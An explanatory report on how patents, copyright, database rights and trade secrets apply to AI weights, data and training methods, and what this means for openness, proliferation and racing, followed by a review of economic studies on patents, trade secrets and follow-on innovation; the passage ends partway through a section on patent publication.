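# How intellectual property in AI model weights and training data affects the AI race and safety

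## What can be owned in an AI system, and why it matters for safety

Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over information, mainly patents, copyright, database rights and trade secrets. Each lets its holder stop certain kinds of copying or use of something that took effort to produce, such as a drug formula or a computer program. A modern AI system consists largely of information, so IP law helps determine who may run, study, alter or publish it.

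The answers to those questions affect safety as well as money. Outside researchers can check a model for dangerous behaviour only if they have access to it, and a safety technique can't help systems whose developers don't know about it. But some models have abilities that few people would want everyone to have, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. And a company that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to test less and release sooner. IP law affects all of this, mostly as a side effect of rules that legislators wrote for books, machines and recipes.

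### The parts of an AI system

A company building a chatbot first collects training data, such as text and images, much of it from the internet. Its staff clean the data, remove duplicates and filter it. In the next stage, pre-training, the company feeds billions or trillions of examples into a neural network, a program in which information passes through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better next time. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

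In post-training, the company trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards the answers it wants. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests at this stage too. Engineers then connect the model to a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and the company offers the whole system to the public. If the company keeps the model on computers it controls, customers send questions and get answers without receiving a copy of the model.

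By this point the company has six kinds of thing that it might keep, sell or give away:

- the training data;
- the code, meaning the programs that prepare the data, train the network, run the finished model and test it;
- the training methods, meaning the design of the network, the mix of data, the settings and order of training, and the knowledge of what did not work;
- the weights;
- the outputs, meaning whatever the model produces for its users;
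- the evaluation and safety results, which record what the model can do, how easily its safeguards give way and which fixes helped.

Weights differ from the other parts of an AI system that can be owned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and most of what that money buys ends up in a file of numbers that costs very little to copy. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the company's help. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence says and whether or not its data and code are public.

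### The legal rights

US law has no special IP right in an AI system as a whole, so protection depends on the part. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a reference work for lawyers, covers the parts one by one. This part-by-part approach also works in most other countries, because they share the minimum rules in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on intellectual property.

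A patent covers a product or process that is new, not obvious to specialists and capable of industrial use. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention, even if they came up with it independently, and TRIPS sets a minimum term of 20 years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must explain the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, an exchange described in the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade Secret Policy*. US applicants do not have to disclose their training datasets, however. AI inventions can be hard to patent because patent offices tend to regard algorithms in themselves as too abstract, though they accept some technical applications. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, includes the example of a neural network in a heart monitor that identifies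 irregular heartbeats.

Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea. TRIPS excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts" but protects computer programs as literary works. The author gets the right without registering or disclosing anything, and it lasts for decades. Where the term is not based on the author's lifetime, the general TRIPS minimum is 50 years from authorised publication. Copyright does not stop independent creation. A rival who observes a program's behavior and writes new code to reproduce it will generally not infringe, and will get a copyright in the new code, as WIPO points out. US law also requires a human author, which makes copyright in weights doubtful.

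The European Union has a separate right for databases, which the United States lacks. *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) lets anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database stop others from extracting or re-using all or a substantial part of them. The right requires no disclosure and lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a fresh term. It does not cover the facts themselves, so a competitor who gathers the same facts independently does not infringe it. In the United States, the compiler of a dataset has at most a thin copyright in an original selection or arrangement.

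A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as using passwords, restricting access and requiring confidentiality agreements. Almost any information can qualify, including a record of failed experiments, which could save a rival from repeating them. The holder does not have to register or disclose the information, and protection lasts as long as it stays secret. The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means such as theft or breach of confidence, but it does not forbid independent discovery. According to WIPO's guide to trade secrets, people may also generally take apart a product they have bought to learn how it works. If someone discovers the information independently and publishes it, the original holder loses protection.

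Contracts can protect some of the same things as IP rights, though they are not IP rights themselves. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, customers accept terms of use, and people who download a model accept a licence. The parties decide what the contract covers, how long it lasts and whether anyone has to disclose anything. They can also forbid things that IP law would permit, including, in some countries, taking a product apart to study it. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so it doesn't stop a stranger who invents the same thing. Trade secret law also covers some outsiders, namely those who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that the information came to them through a breach.

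The table shows roughly where each right can apply. It uses US law for every right except the database right. Contract has no column because people can make agreements about any of the parts.

| Part | Patent | Copyright | EU database right | Trade secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | No | Individual works, often belonging to outside authors; perhaps the selection | Yes, after substantial investment | Yes, if private |
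| Code | Only a technical invention that the code carries out | Yes | No | Yes, if unpublished |
| Training methods | Some specific technical improvements | Only the text describing them | No | Yes, if unpublished |
| Weights | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unsettled | Yes, if unreleased |
| Outputs | Only with a human inventor | Only with enough human authorship | Perhaps, for a large collection | Only if kept confidential |
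| Evaluation and safety results | Perhaps a testing method | The written report, not the findings | Perhaps, for a large collection | Yes, if unpublished |

Developers can use secrecy to protect everything listed in the table. According to Chambers, they commonly keep training data, weights and know-how confidential and patent selected technical improvements.

### Reward and access

The usual case for exclusive rights is that inventing costs far more than copying. The EU database directive gives this reason for protecting databases, which take considerable money and labour to make but can be copied for a fraction of the cost. If copiers can undercut the firm that paid for the work, fewer firms will pay for it. The argument applies easily to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

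An exclusive right rewards an inventor but burdens those who do follow-on innovation, which is new work that builds on an earlier invention. A field that advances this way has cumulative innovation. The owner of an exclusive right over an early step can charge for the later ones or refuse permission altogether. The TRIPS treaty addresses this problem by letting a country authorise the owner of a later patent to use an earlier patent that blocks it, if the later invention is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. The owner of the earlier patent can then claim a licence to the later invention on reasonable terms.

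Patents and trade secrets hinder later innovators in different ways. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes a model much harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions. If the company patents the method, rivals can read how it works but need permission to use it for about 20 years. If the company keeps it secret, rivals need no permission, but they have to rediscover the method at their own expense or go without it. The company could also publish the method without patenting it, which would let everyone adopt it at once but give up whatever advantage the company had. Copyright matters little here, since it would cover the company's code and not the method.

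Whether it makes commercial sense to patent an invention or keep it secret depends partly on how much outsiders can learn about how it works by observing or using it. Secrecy is a poor choice for something competitors can work out from the product, as WIPO explains, but it can suit a manufacturing process that never leaves the company's premises. Training methods look much more like the manufacturing process, because a customer who chats with a model learns little about how the company produced it. Secrecy about training methods is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to the next developer than expensive patent licences.

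### Four outcomes for safety

Whether an IP rule is good or bad for safety depends on how it affects openness, the spread of safety research, proliferation and racing.

How open an AI system is depends on how much of it outsiders can obtain and what they may do with it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) uses "completeness" for the range of parts a developer releases and "openness" for the freedom the licences give. For example, the developers of the language model BLOOM released its weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts how people may use them, so the framework classes BLOOM as "source-available" rather than open.

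The spread of safety research means how quickly and widely safety methods, and findings about where models are unsafe, reach the developers who could use them and the outsiders who could check them. A company can share its safety research while keeping everything else closed. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017) treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate policies with different effects. Bostrom judged openness about safety measures plausibly good for both present and future generations, but found the longer-term effects of openness in general complex.

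Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, through release, theft or imitation. Distillation is a form of imitation in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities.

Racing means cutting safety effort or time to reach a capability before rivals. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams that each want to finish first and can skimp on precautions to do so. They found that extra teams and more enmity between them could increase the danger, and were surprised that better information about one another's capabilities could too. IP affects a developer's lead over its nearest rival, which tends to last if its methods stay secret and shrink if everyone can copy them.

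A single decision can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For example, a developer might publish its model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that some interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights, and a paid connection to the developer's servers does not provide it. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check the developer's safety claims and rehearse attacks with the tools that real attackers would use. This increases openness and gives safety research more people and better material.

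But malicious users can download the same file as everyone else. They can retrain the model to undo its refusals, run it without the filters and pass on the altered copy, all without the developer seeing it. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users but not a motivated one who has kept a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) both discuss the benefit to safety research alongside the danger of misuse. The law offers little help in preventing the misuse while keeping the benefit. Publishing the weights ends their trade secret protection, which leaves the licence as the main legal control, and someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to comply with it.

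The effect on racing is harder to predict. Published weights give trailing companies a better starting point, which could make the leader hurry. They could also make being first less valuable, which would weaken the incentive to cut corners on safety.

The severity of the conflict depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They also point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can reverse the release once the weights are public.

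## Do patents and copyright speed or slow follow-on innovation?

Economists long modelled each invention in isolation. A patent gave people a reason to invent but raised prices until it expired, and good policy balanced the two effects. These models left out inventions that build on earlier ones. When a second invention depends on the first, a patent that rewards the first inventor can also restrict the second inventor's access. Removing the patent isn't obviously better, because the first invention may then never be made.

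Much depends on whether the owner of the first invention and the person who wants to improve it can agree on a licence. The main theories rest on different assumptions about that negotiation. Studies testing them find that patents block later work in some settings and have no measurable effect in others.

### A worked example

Suppose a first invention costs 50 to make and is worth 40 by itself. An improvement to it costs 35 and is worth another 60. Together they cost 85 and are worth 100, so making both is worthwhile.

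If the first inventor has no claim on the improvement, they would spend 50 to earn 40, so neither the first invention nor the improvement gets made.

If the first inventor has a patent that also covers the improvement, the improver asks for a licence before spending anything, and the two agree to split the improvement's surplus of 25 (its value of 60 less its cost of 35) equally. The first inventor makes a net gain of 2.5 and the improver 12.5, so both inventions go ahead.

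The timing of the deal matters a lot, though. If the improver builds first and negotiates afterwards, it can't recover the 35 by walking away, so the two sides bargain over the full 60. An equal split gives the improver 30, a loss of 5. An improver who foresees this problem, which economists call hold-up, stays out. The first inventor, who was counting on licence income, would then lose 10 and has no reason to start either.

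| Arrangement | First inventor | Improver | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No claim on the improvement | 40 − 50 = −10 | Would gain 25 | Neither invention |
| Licence agreed before the improver spends | 40 + 12.5 − 50 = 2.5 | 12.5 | Both inventions |
| Bargaining after the improver has spent | Hopes for 40 + 30 − 50 = 20 | 30 − 35 = −5 | Improver stays out, so neither |

### Four theories

Edmund Kitch argued in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977) that a broad early patent helps later work because its owner can coordinate it. For instance, two firms might each be able to build the improvement in the example. If both spend 35 and only one can win the 60, each can expect to receive 30 on average, for a loss of 5. Both may therefore decide not to invest in case the other does. A patent owner can solve this by licensing only one of them.

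Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer were less worried about coordination. In *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation* (1995), they showed that a patent on the first invention won't block any worthwhile improvement if the parties bargain efficiently before the improver commits money. The patent still matters because it determines how much of the profit goes to the first inventor, and so whether the first invention is made at all (second row of the table). It follows that if a patent does block a worthwhile improvement, some negotiation must have failed.

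Licensing can fail when there are too many owners. Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg raised this worry about biomedical research in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998). Suppose an improvement would create a surplus of 25, but the improver needs licences from four patent owners, and each asks for 10 without regard to the others. The total of 40 exceeds the surplus, so the improver gives up. All four owners would have done better asking for 5 each, but no single owner can bring that about.

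In *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (2009), James Bessen and Eric Maskin considered industries where each invention builds on the last and different firms try different lines of research. An imitator may find an improvement that the original inventor would have missed, and the original inventor can then build on it. Over several rounds, an inventor might even earn more with imitators than without them. Patents interrupt this process when a patent's owner doesn't know what a rival's idea is worth and asks too much for a licence.

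Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, fit most of these seemingly incompatible theories into one small model. A patent owner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to one of two possible improvers. The improvers know what the improvement is worth, but the owner knows only how likely each possible value is.

If the cost is still 35 but the improvement is worth either 60 or 45, the surplus is either 25 or 10. An improver will always accept a fee of 10 but will accept 25 only if the value is high. So the owner does better by asking for 25 whenever the chance of a high value is above 10/25, or 40 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, the owner asks for 10 and the improvement always happens. If it is 50 percent, the owner asks for 25 and the improvement happens half the time.

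Without a patent, the two improvers decide independently, each wary of wasting money on a race. In the model, each invests with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between investing and staying out. With these numbers, at least one invests 97 percent of the time if the value is high and 69 percent of the time if it is low. The average is 78 percent when a high value has a 30 percent chance and 83 percent when it has a 50 percent chance. With a patent, the corresponding figures are 100 percent and 50 percent, so the patent helps in the first case and hurts in the second, even though only the odds of a high value differ.

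If the owner knows the value, the model gives Kitch's conclusion. If instead both improvers can profit, so neither fears a race, it gives the blocking that Bessen and Maskin described. With neither problem, it gives Green and Scotchmer's result. Theory alone can't determine which of these describes an actual industry.

### When a court cancels a patent

People patent the inventions they expect to be valuable, so comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones is a poor way to measure how patents affect follow-on innovation. Galasso and Schankerman instead used the random assignment of judges at the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all US patent appeals and has a computer pick three judges for each case. The most lenient judge voted against a patent's validity in 24 percent of cases and the harshest in 76 percent, so some owners lost their patents because of the judges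 they happened to get.

Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 court decisions from 1983 to 2008, of which 39 percent invalidated at least part of the patent. To measure follow-on innovation, they counted later patents by other owners that cited the disputed one. Applicants must cite a relevant patent even after a court has invalidated it, so invalidation does not by itself lower the count.

Galasso and Schankerman used the random assignment of judges to isolate the effect of cancelling a patent, and found that cancellation raised citations by about 50 percent over the next five years. The raw data show no such effect, probably because owners fight hardest for patents on fast-growing technologies. Two further checks make the result more convincing. The increase appeared only after two years, which fits new firms starting projects better than a burst of publicity. And cancelling a patent more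 than 15 years after its filing date had no effect, as you'd expect for a right that was about to expire.

The 50 percent average covers large differences between fields. The estimated increase was 178 percent in computers and communications, 203 percent in electronics and 320 percent in medical instruments and biotechnology, but there was no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The fields where patents blocked follow-on innovation are those in which products combine many patented parts and ownership is scattered, roughly as Heller and Eisenberg would predict. The estimates for individual fields are uncertain, however. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed each field separately, the effect in electronics was no longer significant.

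The effect also depended on firm size. Cancelling a large firm's patent raised small firms' citations of it by about 520 percent, mostly because more small firms entered. Other combinations of firm sizes showed no significant effect. Galasso and Schankerman suggest that small firms struggle to make deals because they lack a portfolio of patents to trade or threaten with.

These results may not apply to ordinary patents, because only about one US patent in 2,000 reaches this court, and those that do are unusually valuable. In *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues (2025) studied a much broader group of patents, those challenged at the European Patent Office soon after grant. Such a challenge costs thousands or tens of thousands of euros, while a US patent lawsuit can cost millions of dollars. To estimate the effect of cancellation, they used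 the fact that the examiner who granted a patent sometimes sits on the panel that reviews it, which makes cancellation less likely. Cancellation raised later citations by 16 percent on average.

Gaessler and colleagues found the largest effects for the least and most valuable inventions, and they think licensing fails for a different reason in each case. For a minor invention, arranging a licence probably costs more than the licence is worth. The owner of a very valuable invention makes more money by keeping competitors out than by licensing to them at any reasonable price, so licensing can fail even without a misunderstanding or a botched negotiation.

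In their online appendix, Gaessler and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the earlier American results with 38,405 European patents. They couldn't reproduce the finding about large owners and small followers. In fields like computing, where products combine many patents, the average effect of cancellation was close to zero, but it was large for patents that had also led to infringement lawsuits. The American pattern therefore seems to hold for patents that companies sue over, but not for patents in general.

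Patents in computing could still be blocking follow-on innovation even if removing one has a near-zero effect. In the earlier example, an improver faces four owners who each want 10. If a court cancels one of the four patents, the bill falls from 40 to 30, which is still more than 25, so the project stays blocked. Studies that remove one patent at a time will miss this kind of blocking.

These studies also measure the gain from freeing an existing invention but not the loss if fewer people invent in future, because a court can cancel a patent only after somebody has made the invention. Galasso and Schankerman acknowledge this, and conclude that easier licensing in the problem areas would be better than weakening all patents. *The Efficiency of Patent Litigation* (Antill, Celik and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model of US firms that innovate and sue one another, and finds that changing the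 litigation rules can help or harm society depending on which firms end up in court.

### Genes, mice and reprinted textbooks

Human genes are a cleaner test because researchers can list them all and follow the later work on each. Two studies of genes reached very different conclusions.

The first concerned Celera, a private company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Celera largely failed to get patents on its sequences, so it had a lawyer design a contract that would give it similar protection. Anyone could view the data on Celera's website or order it on a disc if they agreed not to pass it on. Academics could use it for free for non-commercial research. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

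Celera's control over each gene ended within two years, when the public project sequenced the same gene and released it. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with ones that had been public from the start. Celera's genes had 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development, and the gap persisted after they became free for everyone. Early research seems to lead to more research, so even a short period of exclusivity can cause a lasting reduction in follow-on work.

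Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no evidence that patents on human genes reduced follow-on research. They identified 15,524 genes that appeared in US patent applications filed from late 2000 onwards. The patent office granted patents on 4,858 of these genes and on none of the rest. Scientists had studied both groups to a similar extent before the applications were filed. Afterwards, the two groups still had similar levels of scientific publications and clinical trials, and the estimates ruled out a difference of more than about 2 percent in either. The estimates for diagnostic tests were less precise, and ruled out only a fall of more than 17 percent.

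As a second test, Sampat and Williams used the fact that some patent examiners grant patents more readily than others, much as Galasso and Schankerman used differences between judges. The results were less precise but again showed no large effect. Simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have wrongly suggested that patents boost science, because the genes that ended up with patents had attracted more research even before anyone patented them.

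Sampat and Williams think disclosure explains why Celera's contract held back research when patents did not. The sequences in patent applications went into the open databases that geneticists used every day, whether or not the patent office granted the patent. Celera's sequences couldn't go there because the contract banned redistribution. A scientist browsing the open databases could therefore find something interesting about a patented gene before dealing with a licence, but had to sign an agreement before looking at Celera's genes.

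This explanation fits other evidence from biology. *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* (Sampat, 2018) describes interviews and surveys in which few academic biomedical researchers reported that patents had restricted their work. Most didn't know about the relevant patents. Researchers had trouble more often when they needed a physical material, because somebody had to agree to send it. The paper also describes a study by Fiona Murray and Scott Stern of 340 articles in *Nature Biotechnology*. Citations to an article fell by about 10 percent after the patent office granted a patent on the discovery it described, most clearly for tangible discoveries. A later study that covered more years and a second journal found a positive effect overall, so the result is fragile.

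Scientists who work with engineered mice need the mice themselves, not just a published description. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Philippe Aghion and co-authors, 2016) studied agreements that the US National Institutes of Health reached in the late 1990s to make certain patented mice easier for academics to obtain and use. Compared with research on other engineered mice, research on these mice then attracted more new scientists and branched into more new directions. Scientists did not create fewer new mice as a result. This finding addresses the usual defence of exclusive rights, that they encourage invention, at least for academics, who have reasons other than licence income to make a new mouse.

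There is much less evidence on copyright. The most relevant study is *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), by Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser. During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' consent, and the reprints were far cheaper than the originals. Citations to the reprinted books rose sharply compared with citations to similar Swiss books, which the programme didn't cover. The increase was largest where scientists had gained access to copies.

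Copyright had covered only the text of those books, but scientists who couldn't afford the books also went without the chemistry and mathematics in them. The study can't show whether weaker copyright would have discouraged authors, because the Germans had written the books before the programme began and could hardly have planned for it.

### How much of this research needed a licence?

Janet Freilich and Sepehr Shahshahani object that researchers studying follow-on innovation have counted work that patent owners have no say over because it wouldn't infringe their patents. Work abroad may fall outside a US patent, for example, and US law exempts much of the research that companies do to win approval for a medicine. In *Measuring Follow-On Innovation* (2023), they used Sampat and Williams's approach to gene patents, separated infringing from non-infringing work, and concluded that 87 percent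 of the follow-on work was not infringement.

Removing irrelevant research did not reveal a large effect, which suggests that counting it had not hidden one in earlier studies. Laura Pedraza-Fariña, who reviewed an earlier draft for the legal journal Jotwell in 2023, notes that the corrected effect was even smaller than the original one. She also points out that the method may exclude some work that did need a licence. Freilich and Shahshahani applied the exemption for medicines to papers that discussed a possible treatment, but scientists doing basic research often mention treatments to impress funders.

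The published version also reports, surprisingly, that gene patents not close to expiry increased the amount of non-infringing research, while patents close to expiry had no such effect. One possible explanation is that scientists moved towards work that needed no permission.

Sampat and Williams had partly anticipated the objection. They quoted a senior patent official who wrote in 1998 that a patent on a gene covers any use of it, including uses that the patent doesn't mention. On that reading, the clinical trials and diagnostic tests that Sampat and Williams counted would have needed licences. They also argued that policymakers needn't settle the legal point, because what matters for policy is whether gene patents held back research, whatever the reason.

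That is a fair reply if the question is whether to allow gene patents, but it is less useful for applying the result elsewhere. If drug developers routinely obtained licences, the gene studies suggest that bargaining can work, and other industries might manage it too. If developers rarely needed licences, we learn almost nothing from the studies about what happens when they do. The company that had applied for the patent ran only 0.1 percent of the clinical trials in the sample, so developers must have bargained a great deal if the patents were as broad as the official thought. But licences are usually private, and courts have ruled on very few gene patents, so it is hard to know how often developers needed licences or obtained them.

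### What firms get out of patents

Blocking some later work might be justified if patents greatly increased the number of first inventions. Managers' accounts suggest that this effect depends heavily on the industry. In the 1980s, Edwin Mansfield asked 100 US manufacturing firms what share of their inventions they would not have developed without patents. The share was 60 percent in drugs and 38 percent in chemicals, as Sampat reports, and far less in most other industries. A larger 1994 survey by Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that manufacturers overall rated patents below secrecy, a head start and other ways of profiting from an invention.

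Software companies are among the least enthusiastic about patents. In the Berkeley Patent Survey of 1,332 young US companies founded between 1998 and 2008, biotechnology companies called patents a "moderate" incentive to innovate, while software companies called them a "slight" one. Software companies also ranked patents last among their sources of competitive advantage.

Firms in such industries still seek patents for several reasons. Preventing copying was the most common in the Carnegie Mellon survey, but firms also wanted to block rivals from patenting related inventions (82 percent of patented innovations) and to avoid lawsuits (more than half). In industries where products combine many inventions, 55 percent of respondents wanted patents to use in negotiations. A company with many patents can threaten to countersue or offer to trade licenses. Stockpiling patents makes sense for each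 company, but it adds to the number of owners a newcomer has to deal with, and it can produce many more patents without more inventions.

Managers who answer surveys may not know what they would have done under different laws, and Sampat suggests that people in software may dislike patents for cultural reasons. However, the surveys' ranking of industries has stayed much the same across decades and countries. Evidence from changes in the law also gives little support for patents. Josh Lerner examined 60 countries over 150 years and found that when a country strengthened its patent laws, its inventors did not file more patents in Britain. He used British filings as a neutral measure of innovation. Lerner couldn't separate the industries, so a real gain in drugs might not have shown up in the average.

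The surveys and court studies suggest that software is a poor candidate for strong patents. Software patents give the first inventor little reward, and the ones firms fight over in court seem to hinder follow-on innovation. Drug patents give the first inventor a large reward, and none of these studies found that they block much follow-on innovation.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured AI development, and the American court decisions end in 2008. Applying their findings to AI requires judging which industry it most resembles, and it resembles different industries in different respects.

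AI moves fast, and a patent outlasts many generations of models. That weakens the case for patents, because developers are already rewarded for being first. It also makes disclosure, which seems to have kept gene research going, less useful. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, when a training method may already be outdated. AI applicants also don't have to disclose their training data, whereas gene patent applications contained the full sequence in a standard format.

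Brief exclusivity can do lasting harm even when product cycles are short. Celera had control for two years at most, and the genes it had controlled still lagged in follow-on innovation afterwards. Similarly, if a developer keeps outside researchers away from an important model for a year or two, they may have built their tools and careers around other models by the time they get access. This is a guess from one case in genetics. Unlike genes, models go out of date, which could make the lost time either less important or impossible to make up.

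Ownership of the inputs is also scattered. Galasso and Schankerman found strong blocking in computing, among other fields, and an AI system draws on methods and code from many companies. Copyright makes this much worse, because a training dataset can contain works by millions of people. If developers need permission for each work, they face an extreme form of Heller and Eisenberg's problem. Even if each licence cost very little, finding and paying everyone could cost too much for the project to go ahead.

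The expense of frontier models suggests the opposite. Like drugs, for which patents matter most, they are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. But competitors can buy a drug and analyse it, whereas an AI company can keep its weights secret. It may need strong protection against theft without needing a patent, and we can't tell from studies of drug patents how much research it would do if secrecy were its main defence.

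High costs also make hold-up more dangerous. A developer that trains a model first and negotiates over the data or methods later is in the same position as the improver who has already spent 35, but may have hundreds of millions at stake. A large developer can perhaps absorb a bad settlement, but a small one might not start. The American court study found that small firms were the ones patents kept out.

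Finally, the leading AI developers compete directly with one another, and Gaessler and colleagues found owners refusing to license their most valuable inventions in that situation. Better paperwork or cheaper negotiation wouldn't overcome that refusal. An owner would have less to lose by licensing a method that made rivals' models safer without making them more capable. But many methods improve both safety and capability, and a company that expects to profit from being known as the safest has a reason to keep even a pure safety method to itself.

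## Does stronger trade-secret law help or hinder innovation?

The patent studies can't settle how trade-secret law affects innovation, because trade-secret protection requires no public disclosure, has no fixed term and doesn't stop rivals from discovering the same thing independently. Cancelling a patent lets others use an invention they could already study, but a change in trade-secret law can alter how many inventions outsiders get to study.

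Secrecy is also the more common form of protection. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) cites a recent survey in which 52 percent of US firms that do research called trade secrets important for protecting their IP, more than twice the share for patents. Steptoe's *Trade Secret Litigation Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) reports that federal trade-secret cases reached a record of more than 1,500 in 2025. Yet economists know much less about secrets than about patents, because they can count patents. Most studies have to infer what firms kept secret from what they stopped patenting.

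### Investing, disclosing and building on

*Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) divides the life of an invention into three stages. First, an inventor decides whether a project is worth the money. Stronger trade-secret law raises the expected return, so more projects go ahead. The inventor then chooses between a patent and secrecy. Stronger law makes secrecy more attractive, so the public learns about a smaller share of inventions. Finally, other people build on the inventions they can find out about. More inventions exist under the stronger law, but a larger share of them are hidden.

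The size of each effect depends on how much outsiders can learn about an invention by observing or using it. Processes are usually easier to keep secret than products. They are also harder to protect with patents, because a patent owner can't easily see what happens inside a rival's factory. So stronger trade-secret law should encourage the invention of processes more than products, and also hide more about them from followers.

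Suppose firms make 100 process inventions and disclose 60 of them. On average, every two disclosed inventions lead to one follow-on invention, and the secret ones lead to none, so the total is 130. If a stronger law encourages three more first inventions but firms disclose only 45 of the 103, the total falls to 125.5.

| Case | First inventions | Disclosed | Follow-on inventions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
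| Weaker trade-secret law | 100 | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| Stronger law | 103 | 45 | 22.5 | 125.5 |
| Stronger law, break-even | 107.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 130 |

The stronger law would have to bring 7.5 extra inventions, not three, to make up for the lost disclosure.

The answer changes if the inventions are more visible. If outsiders can work out enough about each secret invention to produce 0.3 follow-on inventions from it, the total is 142 under the weaker law and 142.9 under the stronger one. The stronger law then gives a slightly higher total, even though firms disclose just as little as before.

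### When US states strengthened the law

Until the 1980s, American trade-secret law came mostly from court decisions and varied from state to state. In 1979 a national commission published a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and nearly every state adopted it over the following decades. The act generally strengthened protection, for example by treating merely acquiring a secret by improper means as misappropriation. Because states adopted it at different times, economists can compare states that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet.

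The economist Ivan Png scored each state's trade-secret protection from 0 to 1, and Ganglmair and Reimers used the scores to study about 1.45 million patents with priority dates between 1976 and 2008. They included only patents whose American inventors and owners were all in one state, so they knew which state's law applied. The average adoption raised a state's score by 0.42. Ganglmair and Reimers estimate that a change of that size reduced process patents by about 5.0 percent and product patents by about 0.6 percent, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

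The visibility argument predicts this pattern. As a check, Ganglmair and Reimers reran their analysis as if each state had adopted the law one to four years earlier than it did, and the effect on the share of process patents disappeared, as expected if the law caused it. But they found the shift only in discrete technologies, such as chemicals and drugs, where a product rests on few inventions. The effect was not statistically significant in complex technologies such as telecommunications and semiconductors, where firms tend to combine patents with secrets, and AI looks more like this group.

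The patent data also stop at the second stage. Ganglmair and Reimers couldn't observe secret inventions, so their conclusions about follow-on innovation and overall welfare come from a simulation. They assumed, for instance, that followers can access a patented invention two-thirds of the time and a secret process anywhere from 0 to 75 percent of the time. In the simulation, moderate protection increased the total value of innovation, but strong protection reduced it. The best level of protection was higher when research was more expensive. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the real statute encouraged enough new invention to make up for the lost disclosure.

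Some evidence links stronger trade-secret law to more research and development (R&D) spending in some industries. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that the trade-secret statute was associated with 3.2 percent more R&D spending at the average drug company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Spending didn't change significantly among makers of soaps and cleaners or industrial machinery. Larger companies and those in high-tech industries responded most.

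Png's other study of the same statute, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), found that patenting fell 38.6 percent after one year, a much larger drop than Ganglmair and Reimers found, though the effect was smaller in later years. Png argues that the effect shrank because companies can quickly choose to keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, but take longer to release the additional products that better protection makes profitable. Those products contain some patentable parts, so patenting partly recovers.

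The verdict depends heavily on how much disclosure falls. In the earlier example, suppose that 3 percent more spending buys 3 percent more inventions, which is a generous assumption. If disclosure falls by 5 percent, from 60 inventions to 57, the total rises from 130 to 131.5. If it falls by 38.6 percent, the total drops to about 121. The estimates from two studies of the same statute therefore lead to opposite verdicts, at least with these made-up follow-on rates. The verdict also depends on the follow-on rate. In a field where every disclosed invention leads to two more, even the 5 percent fall does net harm, reducing the total from 220 to 217.

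### How much is disclosure worth?

A change in American patent law allows a more direct measure of what followers gain from reading about inventions. Until November 2000, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. It then began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that this made inventions public about a year and a half earlier. They compared US patents subject to the change with European patents on the same inventions, which were not subject to it.

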